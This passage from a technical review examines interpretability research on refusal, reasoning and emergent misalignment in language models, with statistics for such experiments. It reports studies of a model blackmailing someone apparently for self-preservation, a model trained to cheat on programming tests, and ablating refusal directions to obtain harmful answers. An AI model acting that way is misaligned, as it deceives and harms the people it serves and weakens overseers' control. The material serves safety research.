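Some of the fall is due to sample size, because the first column uses up to 25 answers and the second only five. If a model gave an unusual answer once in a hundred tries regardless of its reasoning, the expected standard deviation with five answers would be less than half what it would be with 25. But sample size can't explain the fifteenfold fall in GPT-OSS-20B, or individual cases such as a request about identity theft. For that request, two of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's chains of thought led to compliance in all ten further answers, and the other three led to refusal in all ten.

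For 32 prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, the researchers then cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model continue from there ten times. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first few sentences settled most outcomes, and often the first sentence was enough. For the identity theft request, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the model's opening said it was "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and 0.00 when the opening said "someone is asking me" how to do it. The same openings had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both models had learned from the same teacher.

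Neither opening gives a reason for or against helping. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model takes on the task itself or describes somebody else's request. A researcher who searched the reasoning for explicit safety arguments would miss this.

In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually. The difference may come from this training, or from the model's larger size or different architecture.

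Ri and colleagues similarly found that the choice between refusing and complying changed little after the early reasoning. They cut chains of thought at several points, sampled eight answers from each point and computed 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This value is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, the value for refusing about 5% or 95% of the time. They describe the rest of the reasoning as following through on a choice already made. However, the first 20% includes the opening sentences that strongly affected the decision in the distilled models, so this result doesn't show that the decision comes before the reasoning.

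Turning reasoning off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning did change the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Reasoning made three of the models more compliant overall and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

Removing a single refusal direction is also a less reliable way to get harmful answers from reasoning models than from ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted refusal directions from the markers at the end of the prompt and from the reasoning tokens. Removing these directions increased harmful answers in all four models they tested, but typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

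### Whether the stated reasons matter

Even if the reasoning as a whole affects the answer, a particular reason in it may not. Ri and colleagues looked for points where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and found them in 15% to 34% of the chains of thought. They stopped the reasoning just before and just after each switch, and sampled 100 answers each time. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers. The rest nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

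These figures may understate the effect of the stated reasons. With 100 answers on each side, a 10-point change from an even split wouldn't be statistically significant. About three quarters of the switches came when the model was already giving the same kind of answer at least 95% of the time, which often left little room for change. Because the team made the model answer immediately, the test would also miss a sentence whose effect came through the reasoning after it.

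In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) let the model continue reasoning instead. They studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone over an affair, apparently to preserve itself. For each sentence in the reasoning, they had the model rewrite the text from that point 100 times. A model often restates a deleted idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. They then measured how much the distribution of outcomes had changed.

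In all four models tested, sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. The stated motive therefore doesn't seem to have driven the blackmail. An internal representation of self-preservation could still have influenced the plan without appearing in the text.

Another of their experiments shows that such hidden influence is possible. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, adding this reasoning one sentence at a time. The model gradually became more likely to give the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was decisive.

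Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on blackmail when researchers inserted them into the model's reasoning. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. When a researcher inserts a safety reason and it has no effect, the only cause may be that the model wouldn't have written it there.

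### The same tests before and after training

Copying reasoning between an original and a changed model could separate training's effect on what the model writes from its effect on how the model responds to the same text. Suppose the original refuses 90% of harmful requests and the changed model refuses 20%. If the changed model refuses 80% when it continues from the original's reasoning, training has mainly altered what the model writes. If it still refuses only 20%, training has altered how it responds to the same text. The changed model may ignore text it would never have written, so the copied reasoning should be reasonably likely under both models. KV-cache patching makes a similar comparison, but it transfers internal activity as well as words.

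Ri and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after test by repeating their measurements on models after safety training. Methods that trained a model on its own reasoning left the outcome about as predictable from the first token as before, but the text switched stance less often, and fewer switches affected the answer. Methods that used reasoning from another source made the outcome less predictable from the first token, lowering the AUC by 0.11. They also reduced the number of switches, but roughly as many as before still affected the answer.

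Neither kind of training reliably made models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, the ThinkSafe method reduced the attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to deliberate about safety.

*RFEval* (2026) altered models' reasoning, checked whether their answers followed the altered version, and found that reinforcement-learning-style training can weaken the link between reasoning and answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning became harmful, its answer tended to become harmful too. The reasoning may influence the answer, or the same earlier decision may produce both.

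### Training with and without safety reasoning

Training a model to reason about safety may also change which components produce refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first, imitation, was supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. The second, imitation with reasoning, added an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why each request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that doesn't need a separate reference model.

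The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak, followed by the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Imitation | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

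The two imitation methods, one with reasoning and one without, used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts because it needs pairs of answers, although the team describes the training data as fixed across methods. The comparison between the two imitation methods is therefore better controlled than any comparison with ORPO.

In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. Imitation and ORPO produced directions that were closer to each other than either was to the direction produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's length relative to typical activations peaked between about layers 22 and 30 after imitation and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

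Some of this difference may come from where the team measured the direction. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models start with a block of reasoning whether or not a request is harmful. If the team measured at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did, those models were about to write reasoning, while the others were about to refuse or comply. A different or weaker direction at that point could mean only that the decision comes later.

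The team next patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts within each model to find the components that affect refusal. A positive effect means that a component promotes refusal, and a negative effect means that it suppresses it. After plain imitation, the largest effect in Llama came from one attention head in layer 30, at −0.33. Its effect weakened to −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. The MLP in layer 31 dominated after training with reasoning, at +0.90, while ORPO spread the effects over several MLPs.

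Gemma and Qwen didn't show the same shift from heads to MLPs. In Gemma, imitation and ORPO gave all the tested components similar positive effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. Training with reasoning gave them uneven effects, the strongest being −0.44 for an MLP. In Qwen, MLPs had the strongest effects after all three methods. The team argues that reasoning creates a distinct, MLP-based refusal circuit in all three models, but the similarity is limited because the strongest MLP promoted refusal in Llama and suppressed it in Gemma and Qwen.

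The rankings of components were also unstable in Gemma after imitation and ORPO. When the team resampled the prompts, the new rankings had average correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39 with the originals. The ranking of Llama's suppressing head was more stable, staying in the top five in 98% of resamples.

Steering worked best in Gemma. In the reasoning-trained Gemma model, adding the refusal direction at the layers where it was longest reduced attack success from 36.0% to 17.2%, while adding it at the layers where patching had the largest effect reduced attack success from 38.0% to 32.8%. General knowledge scores barely changed in either case. In Qwen after plain imitation, steering where the direction was longest cut attack success from 32.8% to 5.6%, but it also cut the knowledge score from 59.0% to 30.0%. Steering had little effect on the reasoning-trained Qwen model. In Llama, moderate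 steering reduced knowledge scores to between 0% and 4%, so its results are weak evidence about refusal.

The first set of layers may have had an advantage only because the steering there was stronger. The team scaled each direction by the typical activation size at its layer and then selected the layers where the scaled direction was longest. If they steered with these scaled vectors, the same α added a longer vector at those layers. Repeating the comparison with vectors that are the same length relative to the typical activation size at each layer would test this.

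Steering single attention heads had little benefit, and in Llama it produced repetitive text. One Llama output repeated the question even at a dose of zero, which should leave the activations unchanged. This suggests a fault in the intervention code, so the result is poor evidence about the head. Even in the main steering experiments, the ORPO-trained Qwen model scored 49.5% on general knowledge in one zero-dose run and 57.0% in another, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence that steering had an effect.

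None of these interventions targeted particular points in the reasoning. In Gemma, the direction had a second peak around layers 36 and 37, where the model may store the conclusion of its reasoning about harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that testing whether refusal depends on that conclusion would require patching individual reasoning tokens.

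## When narrow training changes values broadly

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training. Betley and colleagues first described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

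Researchers usually measure the effect by having a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

The rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The paper also cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. In its own tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the security-course version caused at least as much misalignment (4.5% to 8.0% of answers) as the plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), so the contrast in GPT-4o doesn't hold for every model.

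### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard way of extracting them in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

1. Write instructions that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite.
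2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction.
3. Have a judge model score the answers, and discard any that are incoherent or don't show the intended character.
4. Take the difference in means between the two sets of answers, averaging over each answer's tokens at one layer.

To measure the effect of training, a researcher runs the original and changed models on the same prompts and computes

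shift = Δ·v / ‖v‖,

where Δ is the changed model's average activation minus the original's, and v is the persona vector. Chen and colleagues found that this shift predicts how a model's behaviour changes after fine-tuning.

Some of their other results are reasons to interpret the vectors cautiously. When they used the vectors to monitor a model's answers, much of the correlation with behaviour came from differences between types of prompt, and it shrank when they controlled for prompt type. Undesirable traits also tended to shift together, so a shift along the "evil" vector may not indicate malice in particular. A small shift doesn't rule out a trait either, because when the team penalised movement along a trait's vector during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

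### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and compared the shift with behaviour under each method. They defined the persona direction as the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers, and computed its cosine with Δ so that the size of the change didn't affect the result.

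| Training on insecure code | Cosine of shift with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.34% |

In the paper's main comparison, rank-32 LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.41% of the time, which is lower than the 5.1% in this series but still ten times the rate after full fine-tuning. LoRA also produced more misaligned answers than full fine-tuning when applied to the base model (1.84% against 0.06%), so the difference doesn't depend on earlier chat training.

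The shift matches the behaviour well, but partly because the team extracted the persona direction from models that LoRA had made misaligned. The negative cosine after full fine-tuning is also weak evidence about insecure code, because its average over four runs was similar for insecure code (−0.073) and secure code (−0.065). The comparison within LoRA is more informative, because there insecure code moved the model towards the persona and secure code hardly did.

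Drake and Eberstadt suggest that low-rank training can't easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses a misaligned persona the model already has. As evidence, they found that steering the original model towards the persona lowered its loss on the insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the same steering barely changed the loss, as if the task no longer depended on the persona.

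Full fine-tuning does not always prevent broad misalignment. The same team found that after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the 32B model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time. Full fine-tuning on insecure code also misaligned GPT-4o. Even with LoRA, the effect of insecure code depended on model size, since the 7B and 14B models gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank.

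### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to stop a trait from developing. Their method, preventive steering, adds the *unwanted* trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it when training ends. A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the training data fit best when activity along the vector reaches a level t, and steering supplies α of it. The weights then have to supply only

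c = t − α.

If t is 3 and α is 2, training makes the weights supply 1, and the trait stays at that level once steering stops. Training without steering would leave it at 3. Steering away from the trait during training, with α = −2, would make the weights supply 5.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, applied preventive steering to hallucination caused by learning new facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also made up more answers to other questions. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the finished model returned the rate of made-up answers to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventive steering achieved the same reduction with 79% accuracy and didn't lower general knowledge scores.

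They also tried it on ordinary medical data, which don't encourage flattery or invention. Both traits then fell below their original levels, nearly to zero. The formula predicts this, because α is larger than these data require. A developer who applies the method as a precaution may therefore change traits that the data would not have changed.

The method worked less well in an independent audit. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) trained three models on data that strongly encourage flattery or hallucination, which raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the highest steering strength, flattery was still at 28–76% across the models, and hallucination at 70–95%. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and colleagues steered at all of them, which may explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues had already found that steering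 at a single layer doesn't always prevent a trait.

The audit also found that steering against hallucination affected refusals more than hallucination itself. Between no steering and the highest strength, attack success fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the drop came at strengths where hallucination was still above 96%. The starting rates were high because training on the hallucination data had weakened refusals, and steering may have counteracted that. Hallucinating and complying with attacks could both involve answering when the model should decline, so one vector might affect both.

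Steering against flattery had small and inconsistent effects. In Llama, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one set of harmful requests, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so changes this small may be noise. General knowledge scores hardly moved in any of these experiments, so they would not have revealed the changes in refusal.

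Drake and Eberstadt tried the opposite intervention, steering away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. In a 7B model, this raised the share of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. Steering with random vectors of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4% misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an increase from 24% to 51% in a single run, which matches the first of the three.

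They take this as a warning that removing a persona direction can backfire. But subtracting a fixed amount differs from removing a direction, and the formula predicts the result. Training changes the weights so that they supply more of the persona to offset the steering, and the excess remains when the steering stops. The same reasoning weakens another of their conclusions. Steering *towards* the persona during training on insecure code produced no misalignment, which they take as evidence that the behaviour isn't just movement along one direction. But that intervention is preventive steering, so it shouldn't be expected to cause misalignment.

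Removing the direction reduced misalignment in two experiments. Ablating it during LoRA training on insecure code reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6% when the model was later tested without the ablation, while ablating a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. In a finished 32B model that had learned bad medical advice through full fine-tuning, ablation reduced them from 21.4% to 9.8%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares this second result with the steering experiment, which raised misalignment, and attributes the opposite effects to the type of intervention. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in model size and in whether the intervention took place during or after training.

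### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Persona vectors require someone to choose the trait first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers instead searched for whatever had changed. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They then gave the original GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions 44 questions that can bring out misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered with each of 1,000 of the highest-ranked features to find those that could cause misalignment in the original model and suppress it in the fine-tuned ones.

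Ten features stood out. The strongest was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others represented sarcasm. This suggests that the effect is broad because playing a character who gives bad advice makes the training examples more likely, and such a character also behaves badly in other situations.

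The same changes appeared with many kinds of data. Training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or other subjects misaligned GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers misaligned the reasoning model o3-mini. After supervised fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect can't consist only of losing learned refusals.

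The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but the researchers had selected the feature partly because it rose in many of these same models. A test with mixed data gives stronger evidence that the feature is useful. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

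The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on others, so the increase was a useful warning. These results all followed short fine-tuning, and the researchers expect that longer training might change the representations too much for a fixed autoencoder to track, which would require tools such as crosscoders.

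After only 35 steps with four examples each, retraining on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and retraining on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. By the end of the retraining, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour without undoing what the original training taught.

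### Whether different bad data produce the same change

If every kind of bad data strengthened the same persona, one direction could detect them all. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found support for this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of one 14B model on different narrow datasets and computed a misalignment direction in each. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two models fine-tuned on other datasets reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

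Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap. They argue that cosines between raw activations can be misleading, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and two unrelated vectors can look similar if both have large components along the high-variance directions. So they rescaled the activations to vary about equally in all directions. The cosine between their directions for bad financial advice and reckless sports advice then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine between two kinds of data was 0.27, for code and medical advice. Repeated training runs on the same code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs can't explain the low cosines between different kinds of data.

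Their ablation result also differed from the earlier one, since removing the code direction from the medical model didn't reduce its misalignment. The models differ in size and training method, and Soligo and colleagues used only low-rank fine-tunes of a single model. One direction may therefore detect misalignment in models trained in similar ways, but an auditor can't assume it will work on a model trained on an unfamiliar dataset.

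### Whether the persona existed before training

If a direction is extracted from a misaligned model, the fine-tuning could have created it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem by extracting its directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activity reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

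This gave a set of four persona directions for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Much of that overlap could come from using the same contrast in every subject. Directions for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. But the persona directions overlapped with the style directions by only 0.182, so they aren't just a measure of style.

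Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. The original model could therefore already produce the behaviour. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. The directions overlapped with one for the model's usual assistant character, but removing only the part outside that overlap worked just as well.

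The prevention result has a serious weakness because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have prevented it from learning to play any bad character, or from learning the task at all. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation during LoRA training is a useful comparison because their model kept most of the narrow behaviour. 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% when a random direction was removed. The ablation reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it, and this was a single run.

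Removing the pre-existing directions from a model after fine-tuning had made it misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Soligo and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction in a 14B model by removing a direction taken from the misaligned model itself. Misaligned answers fell from 17% to 4%, even when they removed the direction at just one layer. The two studies used different tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that fine-tuning does more than amplify a persona the model already had.

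These experiments can't show where the persona came from, because the "original" model had already been through chat training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They extracted vectors for some traits, including "evil", as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and those vectors still steered the finished chat model. They found similar results in Apertus-8B.

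The steering results don't establish the team's conclusion that the same direction persists throughout training. Vectors pointing in quite different directions can have the same effect, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The experiments show that models can represent such characters long before assistant training, but they don't test whether harmful fine-tuning later uses these representations.

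### Features that rise and fall

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated OpenAI's search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and a second copy on good answers from the same field. Comparing the two copies filters out most changes that come from the subject alone. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good answers gave almost none.

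Between 7% and 27% of the autoencoders' features showed any change in average activity after either harmful or good fine-tuning. These percentages depend largely on how many features the 44 test questions activate, so they don't measure the share involved in misalignment. A feature that is inactive on every question can't show a change, and one that is slightly active in either model almost certainly will.

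Among the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, the majority had nothing to do with alignment and responded to conversation structure, prompt format or particular tokens. The alignment-related features changed consistently across models. Those for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active.

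The team chose about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of the features. In steering tests, 20% of these caused misalignment, while random features from the same top 200 almost never did. Steering a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B with one feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well it steered, so ranking features by shift size only helps find candidates.

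Steering could also restore good behaviour. Subtracting one feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to about 1% in all three fields, and adding suppressed safety features back worked about as well. But steering with the features that most strongly caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't reliably reverse it. So a feature can evidently produce bad behaviour without being the one that fine-tuning used.

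Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. To cause misalignment, the examples may have to show the assistant itself answering like a villain, although the style of machine-written text could also contribute.

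### Overridden rather than lost

This evidence fits *overridden* safety representations better than the other three fates. Harmful fine-tuning strengthens features for bad characters and makes those for refusal and care less active, but the later layers still respond when a researcher adds the weakened features back. The honesty vector that Herbster and colleagues took from an aligned model also still worked after training on risky financial data. OpenAI's fast retraining also supports this interpretation, as fast recovery did in Guo and colleagues' models.

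None of these tests fully rules out a loss, because steering would supply any missing signal. Training a new harmfulness probe on the misaligned models' activations would show whether they still represent a dangerous suggestion as harmful when they make one.

Some representations may also have rotated. OpenAI and Vetter's team both used fixed autoencoders, in which a rotated refusal feature looks the same as a weakened one. Extracting the feature again in each fine-tuned model would distinguish the two.

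## Controls, sample sizes and the order of tests

A researcher has to combine several tests to tell whether a representation has been overridden or lost. Agreement among the tests is weak evidence for one explanation if the others predict the same results, so it helps to write down what each explanation predicts before running any tests.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on customer-service transcripts, and the number of harmful requests it refuses falls from 57 to 33 out of 60. An engineer suspects that the model still represents the requests as harmful, but that a new tendency to open with "Certainly" overrides refusal.

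### An order for the tests

The engineer tests behaviour first, because the results determine what needs explaining. She gives both models the harmful requests and a set of harmless ones with similar wording. If the changed model still answers the harmless requests sensibly, the loss is probably specific to refusal. If its answers have become confused, general damage is a simpler explanation.

She then measures harmfulness on fresh prompts along both the old direction and a re-extracted one. If her explanation is right, both should still separate harmful from harmless requests. If only the re-extracted direction does, the representation has probably moved, and she should compare how the two vectors steer the model. If neither does, she should try other layers, token positions and probes before concluding that the representation is lost.

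Next, she takes the attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction and calculates how much of any change in their contribution comes from the attention pattern and how much from the copied content. This gives her a list of heads to disable or patch later. If no head's contribution has changed much, the MLPs are a better place to look.

If her explanation is right, steering should produce a dose-response curve with the same slope as before but a lower baseline. Flat curves for both vectors would count against it, and she would then train a vector directly to check whether the model can still respond to steering.

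She can test the 33 remaining refusals by ablating the re-extracted refusal direction. If the refusals stop, they still depend on that direction, and she can use patching to look for whatever outweighs it on the requests the model now accepts. If they continue, she should repeat the ablation at other layers and with several directions, then use patching to look for a replacement for the direction.

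Patching whole activations from each model into the other shows at what depth the models diverge. This is less likely to exploit dormant pathways than patching along trained directions. If the effect rises between layers 20 and 24, the weights in those layers are worth swapping, along with earlier weights that could affect those layers through attention.

Swapping the weights of single blocks can give misleading scores, so blocks also need to be swapped in pairs. A 32-layer model has 64 attention and MLP blocks, which form 2,016 pairs. Weight swaps come last because the earlier tests can reduce that number. If those tests leave eight candidate blocks, only 28 pairs remain.

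The swap also tests her explanation again. If it is correct, restoring the right weights should bring back refusals by lowering the score of "Certainly", while the separation between harmful and harmless prompts stays about the same. If that separation also rises sharply, the fine-tuning had damaged harm recognition after all.

### What each control excludes

| Control | Explanation it helps exclude |
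|---|---|
| Running the original model twice | Random sampling of answers produced the difference |
| A harmless fine-tune with the same number of steps, learning rate and answer format | Any training of this length would have had the effect |
| A random weight change of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have had the effect |
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this strength would have had the effect |
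| Random heads from the same layers | Disabling this many heads simply damages the model |
| Several training seeds | The result is peculiar to one training run |
| Prompts not used to build the direction | The direction fits accidents of its own prompts |

Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary instructions, so a control fine-tuned on harmless data isn't a neutral baseline. If the control loses as many refusals as the model under study, the content of the training data probably isn't the cause of the loss.

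Random weight changes can be too easy a comparison. Researchers often measure the size of a change by its Frobenius norm F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 components, so its strongest component is at least F/√16 = F/4. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise with the same norm, the strongest component is only about 2F/√4,096 = F/32. A fairer control keeps the strengths of the update's components and randomises their axes. Researchers can also rescale this control until it changes activations on ordinary text by the same amount as the real update.

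Random directions have a similar problem. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions captures on average 1/4,096 of the variance, so ablating it removes almost nothing. Shuffling the harmful and harmless labels and recomputing the difference in means gives a tougher control, because the resulting noise is concentrated along the directions in which activations vary most. A direction for an unrelated contrast, such as French versus English, is also a tougher control.

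The number of random directions limits the evidence they can provide. If b of N random directions work at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

(1 + b) / (1 + N).

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the real direction were no different from the random ones. With ten random directions, it can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions.

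### How much 60 prompts can show

A refusal rate of 57 in 60 is 95%, but another 60 prompts from the same source would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 60, the interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 89.5% to 100.5%, which includes impossible rates. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 60 requests, the Wilson interval still allows a rate of up to 6%.

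The fall to 33 refusals in the example is too large to be sampling error. A fall to 51 would be harder to judge. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07, but both models answered the same prompts, so the researcher can count how many answers switched. If six switched from refusal to compliance and none switched back, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If nine switched to compliance and three to refusal, the totals are the same but the p-value is 0.15. With independent samples, a researcher would need about 140 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85%.

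More prompts can't show whether the same training would have the same effect again. That takes several training runs, and with only three, the 95% interval for their average is

average ± 4.30 × s/√3,

where s is the standard deviation between runs. For Mistral's ablation result in the replay study, which averaged −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.36, the interval runs from −1.15 to 0.63.

### Testing 1,024 heads

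If none of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads is involved in refusal, testing each at the 5% significance level still produces about 1,024 × 0.05 = 51 false positives. If 20 heads are involved and the test finds all of them, the other 1,004 add about 50 false positives, so roughly five of every seven flagged heads are not involved in refusal.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 1,024, which gives about 0.00005 per head. This makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it can miss heads with modest effects. If the comparison is with random directions, a p-value that low requires more than 20,000 of them. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05k/1,024, and accepts the heads with the k smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, this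 keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted heads at or below 5%.

Held-out confirmation is often simpler. The researcher divides the prompts before looking at any results, uses one part to choose the heads, and tests them once on the other. Retesting the 70 flagged heads at the 5% level would leave two or three false positives. To test whether the top ten heads jointly support refusal, the researcher can disable them together on the held-out prompts. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for the 1,024 heads already searched.

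The layer, token position, steering strength and scoring rule must also stay fixed, because choosing any of them on the held-out prompts makes those prompts part of the search. Paraphrases of one request should all go in the same set, either search or held-out. The effect to report is the one measured on the held-out prompts. The heads that ranked highest in the search did so partly by luck, so their effects there will tend to be too large.

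### Damage to nearby requests

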